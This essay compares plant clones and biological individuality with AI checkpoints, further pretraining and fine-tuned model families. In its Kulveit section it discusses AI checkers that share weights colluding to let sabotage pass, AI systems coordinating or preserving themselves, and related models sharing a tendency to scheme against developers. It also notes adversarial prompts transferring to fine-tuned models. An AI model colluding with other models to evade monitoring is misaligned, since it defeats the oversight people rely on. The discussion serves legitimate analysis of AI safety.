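A new mutation is at first a difference between cells within one shoot, and selection among shoots can do little with it. Drift can turn it into a difference between shoots by fixing it in some while others lack it. The rule, mentioned in connection with dandelions, that a runner is only growth because it starts from many cells is also weakened if an eelgrass shoot starts from just three or four cells, which is fairly close to starting from one.

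AI models don't need this slow sorting. When engineers fine-tune a checkpoint and save the result, every copy of the new file has all the changes. Every copy of the customer-service branch therefore differs from every copy of the medical branch from the start.

Selection can also act on the cells inside a plant before a mutation reaches a new stem. Clarke describes a model by Sarah Otto and Ian Hastings in which cells with harmful mutations lose out to their neighbours, so the plant passes on fewer of those mutations. The model assumes that mutations that harm the cell also harm the plant. Clarke wrote in 2012 that there was little direct evidence of such selection. The 2020 eelgrass study later found that selection against harmful mutations was stronger within shoots than among them. *Somatic selection shapes mutation accumulation in Citrus sinensis* looks for the same process in 28 leaf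 samples from a 149-year-old orange tree in California.

How people grow a clone can also affect how many mutations it accumulates. *Genome degradation in plant tissue culture* compares trees, shoot cultures and embryos, all clones of one walnut variety, Chandler. The embryos come from a culture that researchers started from a single embryo in 1995 and have kept multiplying since. The embryos had many more mutations than the shoots and trees. Ordinary growth may protect a plant from mutation, or the conditions in culture may damage DNA.

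### A grape that is two genotypes at once

Cuttings can preserve a mixture of genotypes for centuries, as they have in Pinot meunier, a close relative of Pinot noir and one of the three traditional champagne grapes. According to Godfrey-Smith, the growing tip of a grape shoot has three layers of cells, which give rise to different tissues and normally stay separate. A mutation spread throughout the outermost layer of an ancestral vine but not the layers beneath, making the plant smaller, changing its leaves and causing the grapes to ripen earlier. A cutting includes all three layers, so every new vine inherits the same combination.

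As a result, an outer-layer cell in a Pinot meunier vine in France is more closely related to an outer-layer cell in one in New Zealand than to the inner cell beside it. The common ancestor of all these cells probably lived in medieval France.

A seed would not preserve the mixture, because pollen and ovules come from the middle layer and the mutation is in the outer layer. The vine can therefore pass on the mutation through cuttings but not through seeds. Similarly, copying an AI model's checkpoint preserves every weight, including those that rarely affect what the model does. Distillation trains the student only on the teacher's outputs, so a peculiarity that never affects those outputs will probably be lost.

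Even the word for such a vine depends on how we count individuals. Botanists usually call Pinot meunier a *chimera*, a term Godfrey-Smith reserves for organisms that combine cells of different origin. He points out that the term fits only if each cutting is a new individual that starts life as a mixture. If all the vines are parts of one very large plant, that plant is a *mosaic*, because its cells came from one seed and diverged as it grew.

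### Births or growth

Harper's equation adds a genet's new parts to its size and subtracts the dead ones. If Pando's 47,000 stems live for 110 years on average and the grove keeps a steady size, about 430 stems die and are replaced each year. Harper and Cook see this as one plant replacing its parts, while the ecologists Torbjörn Fagerström, Juha Tuomi and Timo Vuorisalo see it as 430 deaths and 430 births in a population of 47,000.

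There are good reasons to count each new stem as a birth. It goes through the whole cycle of development again, from shoot to flowering tree, and if someone fells it, the others stay standing. Defenders of the genet can reply that the stems have nearly the same genes, so which of them succeeds makes little evolutionary difference. The sequencing weakens this reply, since the stems of an old clone do differ, and in eelgrass some of the differences alter proteins. But it doesn't refute the reply, because selection among stems also requires that some of the differences affect survival or branching. According to *The evolving clone*, these will be hard to identify because a useful mutation carries along many neutral ones in the same cells.

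The debate is sharpest when a clone never has sex. *Somatic mutations during rapid clonal domestication of Populus alba var. pyramidalis* describes a poplar that people in northern China grow from branch cuttings. Nobody has observed a female tree. According to a 1981 report, one planted forest of 8.8 square kilometres held more than 1.75 million trees. On the strict genet view, the poplar has a fitness of zero, like *Hydrilla* in Florida, unless its pollen fertilises some other poplar. Zero seems a poor measure of its evolutionary success, although the tree owes its numbers largely to foresters, who like it partly because it doesn't shed fluffy catkins.

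On Bouchard's persistence view, a clone that lasts 12,000 years is fitter than a neighbour that lasts 200, whether or not either sets seed, which avoids the absurd zero. The view suits an organism like Pando, which seems to have succeeded mainly by surviving. But if clones only persist or die, selection can only thin out the ones that were there at the start. New adaptations need new variation, which in a clone without sex has to come from mutations in its growing parts. To explain how such a mutation spreads, we have to follow the stems that carry it and the stems that grow from them, which amounts to counting births again. Even Pando's persistence depends on growing new stems every year.

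### Clarke's criterion

Clarke thinks both camps are partly right. She starts with animals, which almost everyone counts the same way, and looks for the reason. A pig begins as a single cell, so the cells of its body start out genetically alike. Its reproductive cells separate from the rest early on, so a skin cell that outgrows its neighbours leaves no descendants in the next generation of pigs. Both mechanisms limit heritable differences in fitness among the pig's cells. There can still be such differences between whole pigs, so selection acts mainly on pigs.

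In her view, a unit is an individual to the degree that mechanisms suppress heritable differences in fitness among its parts and maintain them between it and other units. The mechanisms don't have to be the ones that pigs have. A stem and a whole clone can therefore both be individuals to some degree at the same time.

Shared roots are a good test because they can either reduce or increase the difference between stems. Suppose stem A makes 12 units of sugar in a season, stem B makes 4, and each new stem takes 2 units to grow. Without sharing, A produces 6 new stems and B produces 2. The roots might pool the sugar and divide it equally, or they might send more to the faster-growing stem, so that half of B's sugar goes to A.

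| Root connection | New stems from A | New stems from B | A's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No sharing | 6 | 2 | 75% |
| Equal sharing | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Sugar moves to the faster grower | 7 | 1 | 87.5% |

Now suppose A does better because of a mutation that its new stems inherit. If the stems share sugar equally, this advantage does not help the mutation spread, so selection among the stems stops and the pair behaves like one individual. If sugar flows to the faster grower, the shared root increases competition between the stems, and the mutation spreads more quickly than it would between unconnected trees. If A merely stands in a sunnier spot, its success has no lasting genetic effect in any of the three cases. So to tell how many individuals there are, we need to know how the root distributes sugar as well as whether the stems share a root. The Pando study did not measure how the sugar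 was distributed.

The same reasoning makes the unresolved question about Pando's mutations more important. If aspens protect the cells that make new stems from mutation, the stems have few heritable differences, and Harper's view that Pando is a single individual seems well supported. If the grove is full of mutations that have spread and mixed over thousands of years, even neighbouring stems may belong to different lineages, and selection could act between them. Either possibility would produce a weak link between how far apart stems are and how many mutations they share. The case for treating each shoot as an individual is stronger in eelgrass, because drift makes each shoot more genetically uniform and more different from the others. The 2020 study concludes that eelgrass shoots are a basic level of selection and individuality.

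A company's computing budget can act like a root system. Suppose the medical and customer-service models earn different amounts. If the company always gives each model half of its servers, the one that earns more gets no extra servers for it. If it moves servers every month to the model that earns more, a small advantage soon becomes a large one. On Clarke's criterion, the two models are closer to being a single individual under the first policy, although each model's weights are the same under both.

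### Kulveit's comparison with AI

Jan Kulveit's 2025 essay *The Pando Problem* uses the aspen to loosen assumptions that people carry over from human beings. With a human climber, Kulveit notes, nobody asks whether it was the body or the mind that reached the summit. With an AI system, there are several candidates for the thing that acts:

- a single conversation, whose apparent personality takes shape as it goes along and may not last
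- a model, meaning all the conversations that run on one set of weights
- a model family, which developers keep updating and fine-tuning while its name and character stay roughly the same
- a character, such as a helpful assistant, which is one of several that the same weights could support and which fine-tuning could probably recreate on different weights
- all the leading AI systems together, insofar as similar training makes them behave like a loosely coordinated whole.

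The choice matters because many plans for AI safety have AI systems check one another. One system might write code while another looks for sabotage in it. Such plans treat the two as separate players with separate interests, and Kulveit points out that the predictions of game theory depend on who the players are. He suggests trying to hold a sword fight between your own hands, with a toothpick in each. A real fight is hard to stage because whatever controls the right hand knows too much about what the left will do.

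Suppose a checker misses one act of sabotage in ten. Two checkers that fail independently would both miss only one in a hundred. If they share the same weights and blind spot, they may both miss one in ten, so the second adds almost nothing. Kulveit is more worried about cooperation than about blind spots. A system that expects others like it to let something pass may take that as a reason to do the same, even if they never communicate. He extends this to different models with similar training, so buying the checker from another company might not solve the problem.

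Kulveit supports this mostly with thought experiments, along with some short stories he asked ChatGPT to write about AI systems preserving or coordinating themselves. He says he aims to improve people's intuitions, and he guesses that experiments could already demonstrate some of these abilities. So the essay gives good reasons not to assume that two checkers are independent, but little idea of how often they would collude. Kulveit also warns of the opposite mistake, that people who picture an AI as one humanlike self may expect its goals to be more stable than they are.

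The greatest weakness of the comparison with Pando is that an AI model's behaviour might depend on what it regards itself as part of, whereas a stem's does not. *The Artificial Self*, a related paper, reports that telling a model to identify with its weights, its character or some other unit can change its behaviour as much as giving it different goals. A developer may therefore have some control over which unit acts.

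Kulveit says much less about training. He describes Pando's trees as genetically identical, which makes them like copies of an unchanged checkpoint. The real grove accumulates differences, so it is more like a family of models trained differently from one checkpoint. Kulveit says it may be natural to count a model that developers keep updating as one individual if its character, name and use stay fairly consistent. But he doesn't say how much change would end that individual, or what happens when one model is developed into two. If two companies fine-tuned the same checkpoint for opposite purposes and both kept its name and friendly manner, his essay gives no way to decide whether they would have one individual or two.

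## Further pretraining of a single checkpoint

Developers usually train a language model first on a huge general collection of text, then train the same weights further on smaller collections chosen for some purpose. If only one set of weights exists throughout, it seems natural to say that one model has changed. But developers often keep the earlier checkpoint too, in which case there are two models.

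### The stages of Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the intermediate checkpoints, data and code of its Olmo models, so outsiders can follow a model through its whole training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute made two base models, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Its unit of text is the token, which here means a word or piece of a word and is unrelated to the philosophers' types and tokens.

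The first stage, pretraining, used web pages, academic papers, code and similar material. The second stage, midtraining, combined the best pretraining text with mathematics and coding problems, general-knowledge questions and examples of following instructions. In the last stage, the team trained the model on long documents, which raised the amount of text it could handle at once from about 8,000 tokens to about 65,000. The table gives the figures for the larger model. A GPU-day is one graphics processor working for one day.

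| Stage | Tokens | Hardware and time | GPU-days |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion | 9.5 days on 512 GPUs, then 35 days on 1,024 | about 40,700 |
| Midtraining | 100 billion in each of two runs | 1.5 days on 1,024 GPUs, half for each run | about 1,500 |
| Long documents | 100 billion | about 1 day on 1,024 GPUs | about 1,000 |

The times for the last two stages include some merging and evaluation. Even so, they account for only about 6 per cent of the GPU time that went into the base model.

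The checkpoint numbering makes the training look less continuous than it was. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses a list of Olmo 3 checkpoints that runs from step 0 to step 1,413,814 in the first stage. The count restarts for each later stage, reaching 47,600 in the second and 11,921 in the third. But midtraining started from the weights produced by pretraining. The larger model's training did split briefly into two parallel midtraining runs, whose results the team then merged.

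### What a model gains and forgets

Midtraining, a short extra stage after pretraining, can change behaviour more than a much longer stretch of ordinary pretraining. *How2Everything* (2026) tracks the older OLMo 2 models on How2Bench, a test based on how-to instructions from the web. The 7-billion-weight model's score rose from 8.84 to 10.43 over the last fifth of pretraining (steps 743,000 to 928,646), then to 22.29 after midtraining. Some of the gain from midtraining may come from learning the kind of answer the test rewards rather than from new practical knowledge.

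Forgetting is harder to measure, because developers mostly test the skills they are trying to improve. As a precaution, they repeat old material in later stages. The long-document stage of Olmo 3 also included midtraining data, and the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes another long-text stage in which 75 per cent of the material was pretraining data of normal length. This presumably limits forgetting, but we can't tell from it how much still happens. The How2Bench figures include one small drop, which could easily be noise. The smallest OLMo 2 model scored 6.39 after midtraining and 5.96 after the fine-tuning that followed.

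A lower score counts as forgetting only if both scores come from the same model, or from a model and its descendant. In the comparisons by Ettinger and colleagues, the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 base model scores 39.7 on coding against 20.5 for its OLMo 2 counterpart, but only 53.8 on a set of medical questions against 62.2. The lower medical score is not forgetting, because the team trained Olmo 3 from scratch and did not start from OLMo 2's weights. Someone who thinks of Olmo as one model that the institute keeps updating would wrongly conclude that it had learned to program and forgotten some medicine.

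### Overwriting and branching

Suppose the Olmo team had disk space for only one checkpoint and overwrote it with each new state. Each state would have exactly one successor, which replaced it, so the number of models would stay at one. Godfrey-Smith thinks the ordinary word "reproduction" will do for what evolution needs, but he grants that John Maynard Smith's "multiplication" and Stephen Jay Gould's "plurification" make it clearer that replacement alone is not enough.

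Whether a checkpoint is overwritten or copied affects how long selection can continue. Suppose eight laboratories each have one model, which they overwrite whenever they train it further. If the half with the worst models give up every year, only one model remains after three years. The better models have lasted longer, but none has become more common, and selection ends because there are no alternatives left. If the surviving laboratories could copy their checkpoints and train the copies differently, they could replace the lost models each year and selection could continue.

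Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, built its model Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, a checkpoint made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor pretrained it further and then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. An attempt can involve hundreds of actions, and according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company can overwrite the model's weights with newly trained ones during an attempt. The model then continues from the work already done. If every update made a new model, one model would start fixing a bug and another would finish it, so it is simpler to say that the same model improved partway through the task.

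If developers instead keep the old checkpoint and train a copy, both models exist afterwards, and someone can use, change or delete either without affecting the other. This fits Godfrey-Smith's general definition of reproduction.

Godfrey-Smith also notes that reproduction can shade into transformation. His example is the prion, the agent of mad cow disease. A prion is a misfolded protein that makes normally folded proteins of the same kind take on its shape. The second protein can be called the offspring of the first, though it already existed, with the same sequence of amino acids, and was only refolded. Godfrey-Smith considers this a very dubious case of reproduction.

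Overwriting a checkpoint is closer to pure transformation than the prion is, because there is no second object. Branching combines transformation with copying. An engineer copies the file, which makes a second model, and training then transforms one of the two. Selection among models needs both copying, which multiplies them, and training, which makes them different. Copying alone produces the thousands of identical assistants that Janzen would count as one individual, while a model that is trained but never copied remains one model that keeps changing.

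Saved checkpoints from a single run are hard to classify. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) counts 267 published checkpoints for the smallest OLMo 2 model. Each is a separate file that anyone can download and train further, but researchers probably use most of them for little except looking back at the run. It seems best to treat each checkpoint, like a seed in a seed bank, as a possible founder of a new line, and to count the line only once someone trains the checkpoint further.

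The same training can end in one model or two, depending on what happens to the old file. After releasing Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues let their best run of reinforcement learning continue for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. Because the earlier version was already public, there were now two models. If the team had waited three weeks and published only the later state, there would have been one, with the same weights as Olmo 3.1 Think. Gardeners accept this way of deciding whether something has reproduced, odd as it may seem. They count one vine after moving it to a new spot, but two after planting a cutting and leaving the old vine in place.

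### Why learning is a better comparison than plant growth

So far, "growth" has meant any change that leaves only one individual. Taken literally, the word describes plants much better than it describes further training. A plant grows by adding parts, which are what Harper counts. Cursor's training adjusted Kimi K2.5's 1.04 trillion weights without making the main network any larger, so by Harper's measure the model didn't grow.

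Developers can add new parts to a model. Cursor gave Composer 2 extra layers that predict several tokens ahead, so that the finished model could answer faster. It initialized these layers from scratch and attached them to a checkpoint from the middle of the further pretraining. But the model got better at programming mainly through changes to its existing weights.

The changes that further training makes to a model's weights are very unlike mutations. A mutation is a rare accident, and its usefulness doesn't affect whether it occurs. A training step can adjust every weight in a model, and the algorithm moves each one in the direction that should reduce the error. Developers choose the data and the goal, but not the new value of any particular weight.

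Further pretraining also differs from an oak's growth because it alters what is already there. An oak keeps last year's wood when it adds this year's, but a model must store what it learns about medicine in weights that it also uses for poetry and arithmetic. New training can therefore damage old abilities, which is why forgetting is a concern in further pretraining.

It is harder to say how far the weights move, but Cursor gives one indirect figure. At each step of reinforcement learning, it updated the copies of the model running in the United States and Europe by sending only the differences from the previous version, which compressed to "a handful of gigabytes". A full copy of a trillion weights would take about 500 gigabytes even at half a byte per weight, so the data for one update was roughly one per cent of the size of the whole model. Compressed size is only a rough guide to how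 much the weights changed, and many small updates can add up to a large change. The figure also leaves out the further pretraining that came before the reinforcement learning.

The number of training steps isn't a reliable guide either. For the larger Olmo 3 model, the team reduced the step size η to about a tenth of its peak by the end of pretraining, so a thousand late steps may move the weights much less than a thousand early ones. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* compared how a small OLMo 2 model represented text at 30 points in its training and found a general trend, but the results were inconsistent across checkpoints.

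Learning within one life fits all this better. When a woman trains as a doctor at forty, her experience changes connections already in her brain, but she doesn't grow new organs. She may lose some of her school Latin through disuse, but she is still one person. Early training on a planned schedule, like the three stages of Olmo 3, might seem closer to development, since the team set the order in advance, much as a species typically develops in a certain order. Cursor's further training of Kimi K2.5 is more like learning a trade, because another company decided on it after the original training was over.

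One of Cursor's later methods looks much like learning from a reminder. *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of a model that tries to use a tool it doesn't have. The trainers insert a hint at that point listing the available tools, and see how the model's choices change. They then adjust the weights so that the model makes similar choices without the hint. This is distillation, with the hinted model as the teacher and the unhinted model as the student, but both have the same weights. If all distillation counted as reproduction, as Dalla Riva's rule suggests, this model would be its own parent. The rule makes more sense if it applies only where the student is a separate network.

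Further pretraining differs from a person's learning in that its results can be inherited. The doctor's children have to go to medical school themselves, whereas every copy of a further-trained checkpoint starts with everything the checkpoint learned. What it learned can also affect later training. Cursor gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of further pretraining, then gave all three versions the same short fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better beforehand earned higher rewards afterwards. Three versions of one model aren't much evidence, but they suggest that differences made in further pretraining can persist through later training.

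Further pretraining resembles learning in an organism that can pass on what it has learned. Unlike a student, a checkpoint can also be copied just before it is trained further. If only one copy receives the training, there will be two individuals that share a history up to the copying and diverge afterward.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

When Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026, people argued in public about whether it was really a new model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) attributed the improvement to "our first continued pretraining run" and did not mention Moonshot's Kimi. Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy* reports that a developer called Fynn soon found an internal model name beginning with "kimi-k2p5-rl", and that Elon Musk commented, "Yeah, it's Kimi 2.5." The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot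 employees with the discovery.

The companies agree on the basic facts. In its technical report, Cursor names Kimi K2.5 as the base and describes further pretraining on mostly code, followed by reinforcement learning that could change every weight. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot says it is proud that its model could "provide the foundation" and describes Cursor's access as part of an authorised commercial partnership.

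The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, as saying that only about a quarter of the compute used for the final model came from the base. By that estimate, if Moonshot used 100 units of compute on Kimi K2.5, Cursor used about 300 more. The Decoder reported a quarter of the *pretraining*, which would be a different claim, since Robinson's wording appears to include reinforcement learning. He was defending his company at the time, which is a reason for some caution about the figure.

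Commentators drew opposite conclusions from it. Techzine's *Cursor’s advanced AI coding model has Chinese origins* said Composer 2 was essentially just Kimi 2.5. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* argued that the base mattered less than people thought, because Cursor had done so much work on top of it.

But the amount of computing is a poor measure of how much of the finished model is Cursor's. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into producing long attempts at tasks, and the change to the weights after each round can be small. A company could use three times as much computing as the original training and still leave most of what the model knew in place, or use very little and change the behaviour that customers care about most.

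Test scores measure the change more directly, but the result depends on the test. On CursorBench, which Cursor made from its own engineers' work, Cursor reports 36.0 for Kimi K2.5 and 61.3 for Composer 2. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test, Composer 2 scored 73.7. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 when Cursor ran it, but Moonshot reported 73.0, so the improvement was either 8.6 points or 0.7. The gain was largest on CursorBench, the test closest to the training. All the tests in this comparison are of software work, so they wouldn't show whether the model had become worse at other things.

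A forum post called *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* offers a better way to describe the disagreement. Two models have the same *pretrain identity* if they come from the same pretraining run, and the same *parameter identity* only if their weights are identical. Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 share the first but not the second. Neither sense is correct for every purpose. According to the post, models with a shared training history are more likely to share hidden faults, such as a tendency to scheme against their developers. Composer 2 would therefore be a doubtful choice for checking code written by Kimi K2.5, even if their scores were very different. A customer who only wants to know which model fixes more bugs can ignore the shared history.

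Origin also matters to politicians. Two committees of the US House of Representatives have recommended keeping AI models developed in China out of federal information systems, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of the geopolitical risk. If such a ban depended on where the original pretraining took place, no amount of further training in America would exempt Composer 2.

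Moonshot's licence instead requires a product with more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue to prominently display the Kimi name if it uses the software "or any derivative works", according to a user who quotes it on Cursor's forum in *Share your experience with Composer 2!*. Financial Express puts Cursor's annual revenue above 2 billion dollars, or more than 160 million a month, though the partnership may have set different terms. The clause can apply whether or not Composer 2 is a new model, because a derivative work can be new and still carry obligations tied to the original, as a film adaptation of a novel does.

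Cursor's training fairly clearly counts as multiplication, because Moonshot's model did not disappear when Cursor trained its copy, and the two models can now succeed or fail separately. Critics were right that Cursor should have named the parent, as Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger admitted, but parent and offspring are still different individuals.

The amount of training doesn't determine whether further pretraining is growth or reproduction, even though some laws use compute thresholds. According to *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, MiniMax made its M1 model by training its earlier Text-01 on another 7.5 trillion tokens, more than Olmo 3's entire pretraining. If MiniMax had kept no copy of Text-01, it would still have had only one model.

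Product names can also mislead people about descent. Cursor says that it built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, and it used a different training algorithm for the further pretraining of Composer 2.5, which suggests that it started again from Moonshot's weights. If so, the two models are siblings, although their names make Composer 2.5 sound like Composer 2 with more training. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* puts Cursor's own share of the computing for Composer 2.5 at 85 per cent. If Cursor calculated this share in the same way as it did for Composer 2, it used nearly twice as much computing on Composer 2.5 as on Composer 2.

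### If further training is only growth

Suppose a company has an assistant with a hundred million users. Every month the company trains the model further, replaces the weights on all its servers and deletes the old ones. Anyone who counts this as growth, and also follows Janzen in counting identical copies as one individual, must say that the model has never reproduced. They must say the same of the poplar that grows across northern China without setting seed.

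When the company shuts the assistant down, it will leave no descendants, however many people used it. Until then, it may still become far more capable, because training can improve a single model indefinitely without selection among models. So a lack of descendants is no evidence that a model is weak or safe.

Lines this pure are probably rare, because companies usually do some branching internally even when the public sees one model at a time. In fine-tuning the larger Olmo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates in parallel for 36 hours before evaluating the results. Someone who looked only at the published versions would miss those short-lived branches and the selection among them.

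Keeping even one old checkpoint gives a company an alternative to retraining when a model forgets something. Suppose the assistant lost its knowledge of drug interactions during last month's training. If the company still has the weights from before that training, it can compare the two versions and go back to the older one, which ends the newer line after a month. Otherwise, it has to try to teach the model again.

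## Fine-tuning one base model into many

Once a developer publishes a checkpoint, many people can train copies of it at the same time for different purposes. A hospital might fine-tune one copy to summarise patients' notes, while a games studio fine-tunes another to write character dialogue. Many developers share the results on Hugging Face, the largest public collection of AI models. When they upload a model, they can name the one they started from, and researchers have used these records to draw family trees with base models at the roots.

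### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, gathered the site's records for 1.86 million models. One of their trees starts from Granite 3.1, a language model made by IBM, and contains 147 models over five generations. IBM's model had 18 children, of which five were fine-tuned versions and 13 were quantizations, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had children of their own.

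Many trees are broad and shallow like this one, although some lines run to nearly 40 generations. Counting only fine-tuning, the team found 191,072 parent-child pairs but only 40,922 grandparent-parent-child chains. So about four fifths of the fine-tuned models have a parent that is not itself recorded as fine-tuned from another model.

The collection has kept growing. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, counted 1.88 million models, and Gilestro puts the total at more than three million by 2026. Longpre and colleagues left out more than half of the models they counted because each had fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 accounted for 97.6 per cent of all downloads.

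Longpre and colleagues also had to decide whom to credit when someone downloads a fine-tuned model. They consider it valid to credit either its developer or the developer of the base model, a choice much like the botanist's between ramets and genets. If people download a base model 1,000 times and its fine-tuned versions 9,000 times, the base model's score is 1,000 under the first method and 10,000 under the second. Longpre and colleagues credit the base model in their charts of market share over time.

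Any gaps or errors in the records carry over into the trees. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that naming a parent is optional and that the site cannot verify the answer. The number of links also depends on which relationships are counted. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) reports about 3.02 million parent–child links for a July 2025 snapshot of roughly the same size, but its records also cover merging, adapters and quantization.

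### How closely relatives resemble one another

Laufer and colleagues tested whether models resemble their relatives as organisms do. As a stand-in for DNA, they used the text that Hugging Face stores about each model, including its licence, languages and task, rather than the model's weights. They converted each text into a list of numbers based on how often it used each term, with rare terms counting for more, and then measured how similar the lists were. They found the same general pattern when they tried two other measures and when they repeated all three on the model cards, the longer descriptions that accompany most models.

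Members of a family were more alike than models picked at random. Siblings were also, on average, more similar to each other than to their parent, which random mutation would not produce. Suppose a parent has 20 labels and each child changes two of them at random. Each child differs from its parent in two labels, but the siblings usually differ from each other in four. Siblings can be closer to each other than to their parent only if they tend to change the same labels in the same way. Something like this happens with languages. Large base models tend to have labels for many languages, while the models people fine-tune from them often have labels for only one or a few, very often English.

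Some of the resemblance among siblings may come from their tags and model cards. Each fine-tuned child has a tag naming its parent, so siblings share a tag that the parent doesn't need. Software also writes many of the cards. About 30 per cent of derived models have cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated", so two models made with the same tool can have similar cards even if their weights are very different.

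Laufer and colleagues also tracked individual traits. The licence differed between parent and child in about 15 per cent of cases, and the task in 23 per cent. When the task categories were placed in a single order, 95 per cent of task changes ran in the same direction along it. Licences tended to move from restrictive to permissive, sometimes apparently against the terms of the parent's licence. But developers can change a licence just by editing text, so licence changes are better evidence of how developers behave than of what models inherit.

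Ogawa and colleagues tested inheritance in the models themselves. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to the answers in its training examples. If people then fine-tune the result for something else, much of that improvement should carry over. The team measured it with

δ(f → m) = average of [S(m) − S(f)],

where S is the average log-probability per token that a model gives to the correct answer, and the average runs over examples of one task. Suppose someone fine-tunes a base model on medicine, then fine-tunes the medical model on law. Compared with the base, the legal model fits both medical and legal examples better. Compared with the medical model, it has improved only on law, which suggests that the medical model is its immediate parent. The measure also shows the direction of descent, because swapping parent and child turns the gain into a loss.

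One study built 25 small trees from three base models and seven tasks, and used differences between the models to work out which descended from which. When the models were tested on the training examples, the method identified the right parent 74 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent for guessing in a tree of seven models. The method assumes that the investigator knows every task and that no model is missing from the tree, so it would probably do worse on real families. The result is still good evidence that what a model learns in fine-tuning can pass to its descendants.

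Fine-tuned models can also inherit weaknesses from their base model. Ogawa and colleagues cite earlier work on adversarial prompts, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave. That work found that prompts developed against a base model worked better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts developed against unrelated models.

### The case for calling it reproduction

Dalla Riva sets out when a collection of models is a Darwinian population, in a result called Proposition 43. It has four conditions:

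- Descendants inherit substantial structure from their parents, such as weights, architecture, training data or the tokenizer that splits text into tokens.
- Lineages vary because developers modify what they inherit.
- The more successful a model is in use, the more likely people are to copy it, keep it or build on it.
- Success depends on how the whole model performs across the relevant tasks.

Fine-tuned models on Hugging Face seem to meet the first two conditions easily. The third is less certain, because people may use one model heavily and build on another. A finished tool that does one job well may be a poor starting point for anything else. In the records that Laufer and colleagues collected, the most downloaded model was a detector of explicit images, but the one with the most children was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. That is only one comparison, and heavily used models could still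 have more descendants on average.

Proposition 43 shows what follows if we count fine-tuned models as offspring, but it can't settle whether fine-tuning is reproduction, because it already assumes that there are parents and descendants. The stronger argument for counting fine-tuned models as offspring is that the new model exists alongside the old one, came about mainly because of it, and is the same kind of thing, which is enough to meet Godfrey-Smith's general definition of reproduction.

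Dalla Riva needs further assumptions to predict how the population will change. Proposition 44, for example, holds only if a model's expected success does not depend on how common other models are. This is doubtful in a market, where the tenth AI medical assistant is probably worth less than the first. Dalla Riva accepts that the assumptions are more plausible for populations of tiny laboratory models. In one such population, selection reduced the average error weakly but persistently.

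Dalla Riva's table of biological equivalents is also slightly awkward, because it lists fine-tuning as reproduction but reinforcement learning from human feedback as mutation. In practice, that method, which trains a model to give answers people prefer, is one kind of fine-tuning. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) separates copying from training more neatly. Each child in the simulation begins as an exact copy of a selected parent. Some of the child's "beliefs" may then change at random, which Eicher compares to fine-tuning. This fits branching, with copying as reproduction and training as mutation.

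Eicher's simulation also shows that selection can spread harmful beliefs without any training. Each model holds a set of beliefs, and a test determines which models get copied. In one version, a tenth of the available beliefs came from a group that tended to score well but do harm. With copying but no mutation, beliefs that passed the test but did harm eventually made up about 32 per cent of the population's beliefs. The numbers are invented, so they don't predict what will happen to real models. But developers who use a poor test to choose which models to build on can spread a fault that nobody trained into any particular copy.

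Random mutation is a poor model of fine-tuning, as it is of further pretraining, because both move the weights towards a goal. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao compare three kinds of evolution, including Darwinian and Lamarckian. In Darwinian evolution, individuals keep the behaviour they inherited, and better-adapted ones become more common. This can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour is very rare at first. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned, so the population doesn't have to wait for a rare type to spread. Fine-tuning a model and then building on the result is closer to Lamarckian evolution.

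In the third kind, agent-directed evolution, an individual makes several variants of itself, tests them, and keeps the best for further learning. Not every variant counts as a birth, because a laboratory that fine-tunes ten copies of a model, then deletes the original and all but the best copy, still has one model. If it releases all ten instead, each can have descendants.

Trying more variants speeds up adaptation in Lo and Zhao's model, but with diminishing returns. In the most favourable case, the gain grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of variants, so going from 10 to 100 helps about as much as going from 1 to 10. If the test selects for the wrong behaviour, extra variants only bring the line to that behaviour sooner.

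### The case for calling them parts of one genet

Someone who counts plants as Harper did could accept all this evidence and still see the fine-tuned models as growth of the base model rather than its offspring. A family of fine-tuned models goes back to one pretraining run, as a genet goes back to one fertilised egg. Its members specialise in fields such as medicine or law, much as the cells of one body become liver or nerve. Most of them also have no descendants, like the leaves of a plant. When Laufer and colleagues collected their data, 16 of the 18 models derived directly from IBM's Granite 3.1 had no further models derived from them.

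A liver cell has the same genes as a nerve cell, whereas fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and later models inherit the changes. But inheritance doesn't completely separate the two cases, because some plants also pass on a specialised state, without any new mutation. Clarke notes that a cutting from a horizontal branch of such a plant goes on growing horizontally, while a cutting from a vertical branch grows upright. So passing on their specialities doesn't prove that fine-tuned models are separate individuals.

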